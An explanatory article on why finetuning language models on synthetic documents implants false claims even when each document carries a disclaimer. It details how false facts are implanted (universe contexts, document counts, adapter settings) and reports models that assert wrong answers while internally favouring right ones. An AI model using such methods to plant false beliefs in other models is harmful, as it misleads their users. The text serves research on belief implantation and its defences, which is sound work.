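# Why finetuning stores a claim but drops its framing: mechanistic accounts

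## What it means to store a claim without its framing

Developers finetune an existing language model, training it further on a chosen set of texts, to change what it knows or how it behaves. These texts often contain statements that readers should not take as true. A fact-check, for example, repeats the rumour it refutes, and a novel describes events that never happened. A model finetuned on such texts often learns the statement but loses the framing that qualified it.

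A developer finetunes a large language model (LLM) on thousands of documents, each opening with a warning that it is a "synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The rest of each document is an ordinary-looking article for professional bakers that includes the sentence "cakes are baked at 450°F", although the usual temperature is 350°F. Later, a user who hasn't seen the documents asks the model how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. A person who had read them all would answer 350°F, and might add that somebody was spreading a false figure, but the model may instead answer 450°F.

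Both halves of the example come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of methods for implanting false facts in models. In its experiments, warnings like this one weakened the model's acceptance of blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on its acceptance of more plausible ones.

The claim is the statement about cakes, and its framing is whatever in the text affects how a reader should take it. A disclaimer is framing that stands outside the claim's own sentence, like the warning at the top. An implanted claim is one that the model asserts or acts on because of finetuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "belief" to mean only that a model behaves as if a fact were true, which is enough for the cake example.

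### From text to weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and the penalty, or loss, at position t is

−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the actual token and the terms after the bar are all the tokens before it. If the model gives "450" a probability of 1% after "cakes are baked at", the loss is about 4.6 (in natural logarithms); at 90% it is about 0.1. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters, or weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Truth does not appear in the formula. The disclaimer enters it twice over, since the model has to predict the disclaimer's tokens and since those same tokens are part of the earlier text on which every later prediction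 depends.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how they work in terms that later research has widely adopted. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the original encoding and all the layer outputs so far. Information that one layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it.

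Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head assigns a weight A_ij to each position j up to and including i, takes the weighted sum of vectors v_j computed from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream at i. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes, and researchers often model them as a store of facts. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream vector at each position into next-token probabilities.

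In the cake document, the warning can influence the prediction of "450" only if attention heads carry information about it forward to the word just before the number. Models can read such warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether documents with disclaimers were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false.

Most of these experiments use a training method called synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes it as having a language model generate documents that reinforce a proposition, then finetuning on them as if they were additional pretraining data (pretraining is the long first phase of training, largely on web text). In a standard run, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with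 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents all presupposed the same detailed description of a world in which the claim holds.

Such runs usually leave the original weight matrices unchanged and train a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. The adapter replaces a matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a fixed scale. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, W has about 67 million entries and a rank-64 adapter has about one million. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one pass over the documents with r = 64 and α = 128, followed by a merge, which permanently adds the correction to W. Slocum and colleagues also tried r = 1 and found that one pass implanted claims much less well, but ten passes restored strong results. A claim evidently needs little capacity, so a lack of capacity in a rank-64 adapter is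 unlikely to explain the loss of a one-line warning.

### In context and in weights

While the cake document is in the prompt, the model has the information in context, and its attention heads can read both the warning and the claim. When a user asks about sponge cake without the document in the prompt, the model has only what it holds in weights, meaning whatever lasting change training made to its parameters.

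In-context learning and finetuning generalize differently even when the text is the same. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities they tested, the name always came before the description. They then gave the model a description and had it choose the name. Accuracy was near the ceiling with the whole dataset in the prompt, but near zero after finetuning on the same sentences, because the model preferred names that had been prediction targets in training. Finetuned models did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure. Adding inferences that a model had drawn in context to the training data also raised finetuned accuracy on the celebrity test to a level similar to in-context learning.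 The weights can apparently store the reversed fact, but finetuning on the original sentence alone does not put it there.

Sutradhar and Roger worked with false facts, which brings their results closer to the cake case. They placed a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also applied a Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from the middle layers into the words it points towards, and found that terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their level for a prompt with no fact in it. In models finetuned on documents asserting one false fact, those terms did not appear for that fact, though they still did for other false facts. The documents had no disclaimers, so there was no framing to lose, but the comparison suggests that a model keeps track of where a claim came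 from when it reads the claim in context, and can process a claim learned in its weights as ordinary knowledge.

### Kinds of framing

What counts as dropping the framing depends on what the framing should have taught.

A denial rules out the claim, so a model finetuned on "It is false that cakes are baked at 450°F" should still answer 350°F, whether the denial is in the same sentence as the claim or at the top of the page.

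Labeling a claim as fiction is different from labeling it false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats fictional statements, such as the location of the cartoon town of Quahog in Rhode Island, as neither true nor false. If characters in a novel bake the cake at 450°F, a model that has learned the novel properly can report what they do and still advise a real baker to use 350°F. If the model stored the sentence only as false, it would lose the information that this happens in the novel.

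When a claim is attributed to a source ("according to the bakers' guild, ..."), how much to believe it depends on the source. Finetuning seems fairly insensitive to this. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their finished documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and this made no difference to how well finetuning instilled the claims.

A model should believe a claim less strongly if it is hedged with "may" or "some bakers report". Failure to do so is hard to measure because it is a matter of degree. Models also drop hedges without finetuning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined models as they paraphrased and simplified texts, and found that they distorted the certainty of the source even when the output differed in length by at most one word. When models repeatedly paraphrased medical reports, the markers of uncertainty could weaken step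 by step. This loss happens while the source is in context, so it is a separate problem from losing hedges in finetuning. It still matters to finetuning experiments because language models write the synthetic documents. Experimenters who don't check these documents may blame training for the loss of hedges that were already missing.

### Three outcomes behind one wrong answer

If the finetuned model answers 450°F, it has dropped the disclaimer in the sense that its answer ignores it. The model may never have learned the framing, may have learned it without linking it to the claim, or may have learned the link but not act on it, and each case would need a different remedy.

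If the model never learned the framing, its weights hold nothing about it. An auditor can check this by giving the model the opening of a training-style document and measuring the probability of the disclaimer's words, which should be no higher than before finetuning if the model learned nothing about the disclaimer. Asking the model about the disclaimer is a poor test, because a model can know something and fail to produce it under an unfamiliar wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on identical statements about the capitals of fictional countries. One copy had earlier seen other facts in several formats, such as questions and key-value lines, while the other had seen only plain statements. Both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, the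 first copy answered correctly in 97.7% of cases and the second in none. The second copy had still stored the facts, since its accuracy rose from zero to 96% when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the one that the statement wording produces.

A model may also have learned the framing without linking it to the claim. It can then recite both the warning and the cake article, but does not apply the warning when asked about cakes. To test for this, a researcher could finetune a model on a set of new claims, attaching the disclaimer to half of them, then ask it which claims came with a warning. If the model reproduces the warning fluently but answers no better than chance, that would suggest the link is missing. Models can learn roughly this kind of link. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) got models to cite the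 training document behind a piece of knowledge, but the method required identifiers in the documents, a further stage of instruction tuning, and data augmentation. A result from Jang and colleagues also hints that distant text plays little part in recall. When they put an unrelated 30-token passage before each request, the same wordings succeeded and failed as before, and success depended mainly on the last few words before the answer. But the passage was not a disclaimer, and they added it at test time, so the result is only indirect evidence about the cake article.

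The remaining possibility is that the link exists but does not affect the answer. Testing this requires evidence other than the answer itself, such as a truth probe (a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones) or the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a split of this general kind in *Knowingly Wrong*. After they finetuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, it wrote wrong answers to new questions while its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. Their truth probe gave a less clear result, because it had more trouble telling the trained kind of error from the truth after finetuning than before. Two internal measures can disagree about the same model, so an auditor who uses only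 one may reach the wrong verdict. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

The way the data present a falsehood also seems to affect which state results. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the same model false outcomes of real news events. They generated one dataset with prompts that told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false, and another with prompts that described a coherent world in which the outcome had happened. They removed the prompts before training. With the first dataset, the probe still ranked the true outcome above the false one for some events, while with the second it ranked the false outcome higher for most.

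None of these data carried disclaimers, and this exposes a difficulty with the cake example. The model had already learned about 350°F in pretraining, so a sign of disbelief inside the finetuned model might come from that knowledge rather than from the warning. Slocum and colleagues found a case where this is the likely explanation. A model finetuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text containing it. To attribute disbelief to the framing, an experimenter needs a second model trained on the same documents without the disclaimer, and preferably a claim that the pretraining data neither supported nor contradicted.

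There are three kinds of explanation for why the framing goes missing. On the storage account, the weights may tie a subject directly to an attribute, such as cake to 450°F, in an association that has no place for the conditions under which the text presented the claim. This account predicts that the link between the claim and its framing is missing. On the loss account, training rewards the prediction of "450" in the cake article whether or not a warning appears above it. This is compatible with a missing link or with a framing that the model never learned, depending on which tokens the model could still learn from. On the recall account, the subject of a question may dominate the later layers so strongly that anything else the model has learned or read about the claim has little effect. This fits a link that exists but goes unused.

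## What happens when training documents say they are false

The main evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues' experiments with disclaimers, one of many features they varied in the training documents.

### Making the documents and measuring belief

Slocum and colleagues generate their documents from a description of the false world, which they call a "universe context". It gives several paragraphs of background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For instance, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not specify whether the length of the year changes. A language model uses the description to propose types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents of each type. It writes each document in full, then criticises and revises it. The standard set for each claim is 40,000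 documents, or about 20 million tokens, and costs roughly $80 to generate with Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 model.

Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with an equal number of web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on the mix. The web pages and a masked tag at the top of each document made the model less likely to mention the claim when answering unrelated questions.

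Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility. Egregious claims contradict basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Subtle claims are technical falsehoods that sound right, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing atmospheric methane, or children dreaming in black and white. The other two grades concern events before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 contradicts something that may be in the training data, but nothing basic about the world. The claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 falls after the cutoff, so nothing in the data contradicts it. Claims after the cutoff are a weak test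 of implantation, because the original model often already rated them as likely.

To measure belief, the researchers asked open-ended questions and had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. They also used multiple-choice questions and a harder test, Context Comparison, in which the model reads full descriptions of both worlds and picks the one more likely to be true. Models finetuned on documents without disclaimers gave answers that fitted the false world on most claims, though less reliably on egregious ones. Telling a model during questioning that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly.

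### Warnings at the top of the page

The one-sentence warning in the cake example, which weakened belief only in egregious claims, is vague. It does not identify which of the article's many statements is false, and much of an article about baking is true. Slocum and colleagues therefore also tried a longer preamble that summarised the false world and pointed to the specific parts that were wrong. It too weakened belief only in egregious claims. This makes vagueness a poor explanation for the warning's limited effect, but the test was flawed because the summary repeated the claim once more in every document. That repetition could have strengthened belief in the claim and offset any benefit from identifying it as false.

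A dry notice lowered belief only in egregious claims. A more conspicuous prefix, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", had the same limited effect, so the notice's dry wording may not explain the result.

The researchers then moved the warnings into chat data, thinking that a chat model might be more critical in its usual format. They generated conversations between a user and an assistant that reinforced the false claim, put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply, and trained on both sides of the conversation. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but neither placement affected the more plausible claims. Only an instruction in the chat data to pretend that the claims were true prevented implantation across all four grades.

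In these runs, every synthetic document included the warning and no ordinary web page did. The finetuning data therefore contained no similar documents with and without a warning, and gave the model no evidence that a warning makes a claim less useful for predicting other text.

### How plausible, and how many documents

The researchers had graded the claims' plausibility roughly, using their own judgment, so they also looked for a measure that came from the model. They recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before finetuning, normalised against the true option. They then fitted a sigmoid curve with one free parameter to predict how strongly the model would believe each of the 24 claims after finetuning. For most measures of belief, the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings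 of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much worse predictors.

This correlation applies to ordinary documents without warnings. The evidence that a disclaimer's effect also depends on plausibility is coarser, because it comes from comparing the grades. Sutradhar and Roger, who used the same four grades in a smaller model, also found most of the egregious claims hard to implant.

Belief also depends on the number of documents. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff scored high on direct questions. Beyond that point, belief in egregious claims kept rising, as did scores on Context Comparison. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents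 instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same number of training steps, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions, while belief in the more plausible claims did not drop similarly.

An easy enough test can show that a model has picked up a false statement from far less text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 plain sentences per target, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When direct probes compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the models gave the false one the higher probability 95.8–100% of the time. The models then answered yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, where a fixed rule turned their answers into a choice of city. False choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than with models trained on matching true sentences.

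Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed how diverse their documents were. Models trained on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that required using the claim indirectly. A dose of training documents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test measured its effect.

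Given the dose results, disclaimers may also weaken the learning of every claim, with the large number of documents hiding the effect for plausible ones. If plausible claims are close to their maximum after 10,000 documents, a warning could cancel a good part of each document's effect and still leave the final score almost unchanged at 40,000. Egregious claims were still gaining, so their scores would be lower. A run with only 2,000 or 5,000 documents, all with disclaimers, would be a good test. Without one, the best available evidence comes from experiments that tracked a model during training.

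### Fiction labels

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) compared training Qwen3-8B on labelled and unlabelled documents, as baselines for a different training method. Labels appeared before and after each labelled document, and one called the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". The table shows the share of answers that treated the content as false, with 95% intervals across orderings of the documents.

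| Subject of the documents | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 24 invented novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 50 invented entities from different fields | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The Sheeran and dentist runs each used about 10,000 documents and a similar number of ordinary texts. For each invented entity, such as a novelist, Penman trained a new adapter for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases.

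The model has no earlier knowledge of the invented subjects, so they provide the control that the cake example lacks. The labels made no difference for the novelists and a small difference for the mixed entities. For the dentist, labelled documents led to less disbelief than unlabelled ones, but the unlabelled result varied too much with document order to support the conclusion that labels backfire.

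The Sheeran result is harder to reconcile with Slocum and colleagues' finding on egregious claims. It is very implausible that a pop singer won an Olympic sprint, yet the label had no measurable effect. The two experiments differ in model size (8 billion parameters against 70 billion), the wording of the warnings and scoring, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. The exception for egregious claims may also be less general than results from one model suggest.

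Penman also tested the models every five steps in the two longer runs. With or without labels, they started near the original model's neutral answers and moved towards belief, and the labels did little to slow this. If labels weakened learning and a large amount of training hid the effect, the labelled runs should have lagged noticeably before catching up. The lack of a clear lag is evidence against the saturation reading, though it comes from two subjects in one small model.

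Penman suggests that the label may have too little effect because it has so few tokens compared with the document. The Llama experiments with a long preamble are some evidence against this, since lengthening the warning did not extend its effect to plausible claims.

These labels are an imperfect test of finetuning on fiction. They describe the content as both untrue and imaginary, and they surround texts, such as Reddit threads, that otherwise read as factual. A novel's narration, dialogue and genre mark it as fiction throughout. Results with labels therefore don't show whether a model finetuned on novels would use their events in its answers about the real world.

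### Attributions and hedges

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a source's credibility affects belief, and found that changing or removing the institutions behind a claim made no difference. Replacing the documents' technical language with lay terms lowered belief on some measures, most of all on Context Comparison. That drop may have little to do with credibility, because Context Comparison uses highly technical descriptions and the rewriting often made the documents more generic.

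A related experiment started with poor documents, full of inconsistencies, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to agree with the universe context and state its content more directly raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

The credibility test covers only a narrow range, from respected sources to no source at all, and every version still presents the claim as true. No version attributes the claim to a known liar or a discredited newspaper, where a reader would expect attribution to matter most.

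Models can respond to a statement's source when earlier training has shown which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases in a set of questions and answers. They added statements linking each alias to a person. One random string marked the statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked those that did not. In a second stage, they trained the model only on new statements, all of them accurate, using the same two strings. The model later answered questions better about aliases from the statements marked with the string that had been reliable in the first stage.

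The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed what the model learned from later text. The effect was small, and the model still learned from the unreliable source, whose false statements in the first stage made it slightly worse at answering questions than if it had seen no statements. Still, the experiment shows that finetuning can be sensitive to sources. Its finetuning data showed which strings accompanied accurate statements, whereas nothing in Slocum and colleagues' documents tied an institution's name to the accuracy of its claims.

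In 2026, gabeorosan reported informal tests on the forum LessWrong in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed its claims less if the framing attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject it. A commenter objected that with a single claim, a model might be learning to disbelieve only that one fact. gabeorosan agreed that the difference came largely from phrasing, and added that any mention of athletics or medals seemed to change the result. These tests are too limited to support a conclusion about attribution, but they are a reason to vary both the claims and the wording in future tests.

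There is even less evidence about hedged claims, and how strongly finetuning on them makes a model believe them is an open question. None of these experiments compared documents saying that something "may" be true with documents asserting it outright. The pipeline that Sutradhar and Roger used deliberately removes hedging in a final editing pass, which also deletes any allusion to the true fact.

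### When the correction replaces the claim, and when it comes later

Correcting a false claim appears to work better than adding a warning to it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The 100 misleading passages made up less than 2% of the training tokens, but the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The researchers did not test the original posts with a warning added, so the comparison with disclaimers is indirect.

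In practice, corrections often arrive in a separate document, such as a retraction notice, and copies of the original article can go on circulating without it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly said that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. The result shows that the problem matters in practice, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, because either missing links between articles and their notices or training data without the notices would produce it.

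### What an explanation has to fit

Poor reading comprehension cannot explain the disclaimer results, because the original Llama model recognised the warnings when asked. When Slocum and colleagues had it rate how synthetic their documents looked, it often gave unmarked documents high ratings too, almost as high as those with a warning. Teaching the model about SDF beforehand, by finetuning it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique, did not make later implantation less effective.

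Finetuning also made models rate the documents about their implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible claims, the finetuned models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. So even if a model could apply its scepticism during training, that scepticism might weaken as training proceeds.

The same false statement affects a model less deeply when it appears only in the prompt than when the model is finetuned on it. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, only 8% of the original Qwen3-8B's responses asserted a false fact from the prompt without naming the prompt as the source. Models that Slocum and colleagues had persuaded by prompting often abandoned the claim in a debate, while finetuned models usually defended it. An explanation must account for this difference, since the text is similar in both cases. Slocum and colleagues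 leave open two possibilities, both consistent with their behavioural results. During training, the model may not use its ability to recognise false documents, or it may recognise them and absorb the content anyway.

A mechanistic account also has to explain why a claim's plausibility matters. Disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims in the 70-billion-parameter model, so they have some influence on training. But they did not work on invented novelists, where the model had no opposing knowledge to overcome, so they do not simply teach the model to reject whatever they are attached to. A warning may help only when the model already has knowledge that conflicts with the claim, though the Sheeran result suggests that even this is not always enough. Making the warning more conspicuous or more specific did not remove the need for that prior knowledge, which suggests that the cause is how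 training stores and rewards the claim rather than whether the model notices the warning.

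## How a transformer recalls a fact about a subject

The storage account draws on research into how language models recall ordinary facts. Researchers break a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Marie Curie discovered radium", these are "Marie Curie", "discovered" and "radium". The researchers give a model the subject and the relation, then interfere with its internal vectors to find out which ones it needs to produce the attribute.

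### From the name to the answer

The model's continuation of "Marie Curie discovered" depends on the vector at the last token. The word "discovered" doesn't identify the discoverer, so attention heads have to bring that information from the name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that models typically do this in three steps.

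The early MLP layers first add information about Marie Curie to the subject representation, which is the residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues call this step subject enrichment. After some layers, this vector might point towards "physics", "Nobel", "Poland" and "radium" at once. It can't yet single out radium, because the position of "Curie" can't access the word that follows it.

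Next, information about the relation must be at the last token. In this prompt it is already there, since "discovered" is the last token, but in "Marie Curie discovered the element" attention heads must carry it forward to "element". The vector at the last token then works like a search query. In the final step, called attribute extraction, upper-layer attention heads at that position attend to the subject representation and write the attribute that fits the query, which makes "radium" the most likely next word.

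The evidence comes from two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the model's final matrix to the subject representation at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "suit". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The averaged input encodings of the name's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2, so most of this information comes from later processing. When the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than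 30%.

For the other two steps, they used attention knockout. They set the attention score between positions i and j to minus infinity, which makes the weight A_ij zero after the softmax, so nothing can pass directly from j to i in that layer. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, because information stopped at one layer can cross at the next. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

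They also checked whether the top-scoring token in a layer's output at the last position was already the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and of at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. With the subject blocked, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. In the subject representation, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among all vocabulary tokens, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent token.

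Nearly a third of prompts showed no extraction by attention, so the three steps describe a common route to the answer but may not be the only one. Reading a middle-layer vector through the final matrix is also an approximation, and it is least reliable in the early layers. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, the weights of some attention head themselves mapped the subject to the attribute, so the common shorthand that MLP layers store facts while attention moves them around is too simple.

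Framing can change the subject representation only if it comes before the name. In "Marie Curie never discovered", the word "never" comes after the name, so the representation is the same as it would be without it. A disclaimer at the top of a document comes before the name and can affect the representation, but only while the document is in the prompt. If finetuning has added a false attribute to what the early layers write for a name, the name alone may be enough to retrieve it.

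### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues had already used a method they called causal tracing to identify the last token of the subject as important. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest. If the answer returns, that vector must have carried information that the noise had destroyed. With o as the correct answer and h as the restored vector, the two quantities of interest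 are

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect of h = P_corrupted, h restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

In one example, from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the total. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Vectors at the prompt's last token also had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then.

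A further test isolated the contribution of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring one of the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. Evidently, the low-layer vector identifies the subject, and the middle MLP layers use it to produce facts about that subject.

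Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle MLP layer works as an associative memory, returning a subject's properties when it receives an encoding of the subject. They conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact, and tested this with ROME, an editing method that rewrites a fact in a single layer.

Causal tracing in this form can miss vectors that carry a claim's framing. The noise affects only the subject, and every other word in the prompt stays intact in all three runs, so the method finds the vectors that depend on who or what the subject is. If a prompt began "According to the novel", the corrupted run would still contain that qualification, and the trace could miss a vector that carried it.

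### Answers as sums

In the three-step account, attention selects the right attribute from many. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023) that much of this selection happens by addition. They could calculate how much each component added to the score of each possible answer, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the step from the last vector to the token scores is roughly linear. For attention heads, they could also calculate how much of that contribution came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

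They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found four kinds of component active at the last token. The table illustrates them with the Curie example.

| Component | Source of its contribution | Tokens it would favour after "Marie Curie discovered the element" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The name | Attributes of Curie, such as "radium", "Nobel" or "Poland" |
| Relation heads | The relation | Chemical elements in general, such as "oxygen", "helium" or "radium" |
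| Mixed heads | Both | Elements, with extra weight on "radium" |
| MLP layers | The vector at the last token | Chemical elements in general |

The researchers classed a head as a subject head for a given relation if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the subject as from the relation. Relation heads met the reverse condition, and mixed heads fell in between. No single component has to store the fact that Curie discovered radium. "Radium" gets the highest score because it is supported both as a word associated with Curie and as something that was discovered, whereas "Poland" has only the first kind of support and "oxygen" only the second.

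Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by six that sums two components, neither of which is enough alone. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if a number is even, the other adds 1 if it is a multiple of three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 6 scores 0.5 and passes, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5 and fail.

Subject heads extract the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the score of "basketball". The relation can change how strongly the head attends to the subject, but not what it extracts. This usually doesn't affect the answer, because other components raise the scores of countries above that of "basketball". But it explains why irrelevant facts about the subject often appear among the model's top candidates.

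The additive account suggests how the cake claim could persist despite being denied. If finetuning makes "450" an attribute of cakes, heads that attend to "cake" will add to its score in any prompt that mentions cakes. In a question about oven temperature, the relation adds to the scores of all plausible temperatures, so "450" gets both contributions. To keep the model from answering 450°F, a remembered denial would have to subtract from that score, add more to "350", or weaken the heads' attention to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues tested none of this. Their hand-written dataset was small and covered plain facts whose correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens.

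This account also partly explains why finetuned models failed to recall a celebrity's name from a description. Training on "A is B" strengthens the route that enriches A and extracts B. A question that starts from B needs a different route, which that training does not build.

### Variation between models and between facts

Other researchers have confirmed parts of this picture but found that the details depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected strong effects in the early MLP layers at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the early attention layers had larger effects. However, the methods didn't fully agree for these Qwen-based models. Restoring early attention outputs recovered the answer, but putting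 corrupted outputs back into those layers barely weakened the recovery. Setting the outputs to zero, a cruder intervention, again pointed to attention.

This difference matters for the disclaimer experiments because Slocum and colleagues used a Llama model, while Penman used Qwen3-8B, as did Sutradhar and Roger. Choe and colleagues' main Qwen results come from earlier-generation models with only 1.5 billion parameters, so Qwen3-8B may work differently. But an explanation of the lost framing that depends specifically on early MLP layers may not apply equally to the Llama and Qwen results.

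*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studied three multilingual models and found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM. In EuroLLM and XGLM, both attention and late MLP layers performed extraction, and the late MLP layers did most of it in many languages other than English.

Fierro and colleagues also moved the last token's vector from one prompt into another at the same layer. For example, they might take it from "The capital of France is" and insert it into "The language spoken in Germany is". At certain middle layers, the model then answered "Berlin". The inserted vector supplied the relation, "capital of", but the country still came from the second prompt. When the two prompts were in different languages, vectors inserted at slightly later layers also determined the language of the answer. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the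 last token therefore receives the relation first and the language second, before extracting the attribute from the subject. The subject representation seems largely independent of language, since a query built in English works on a subject named in Spanish.

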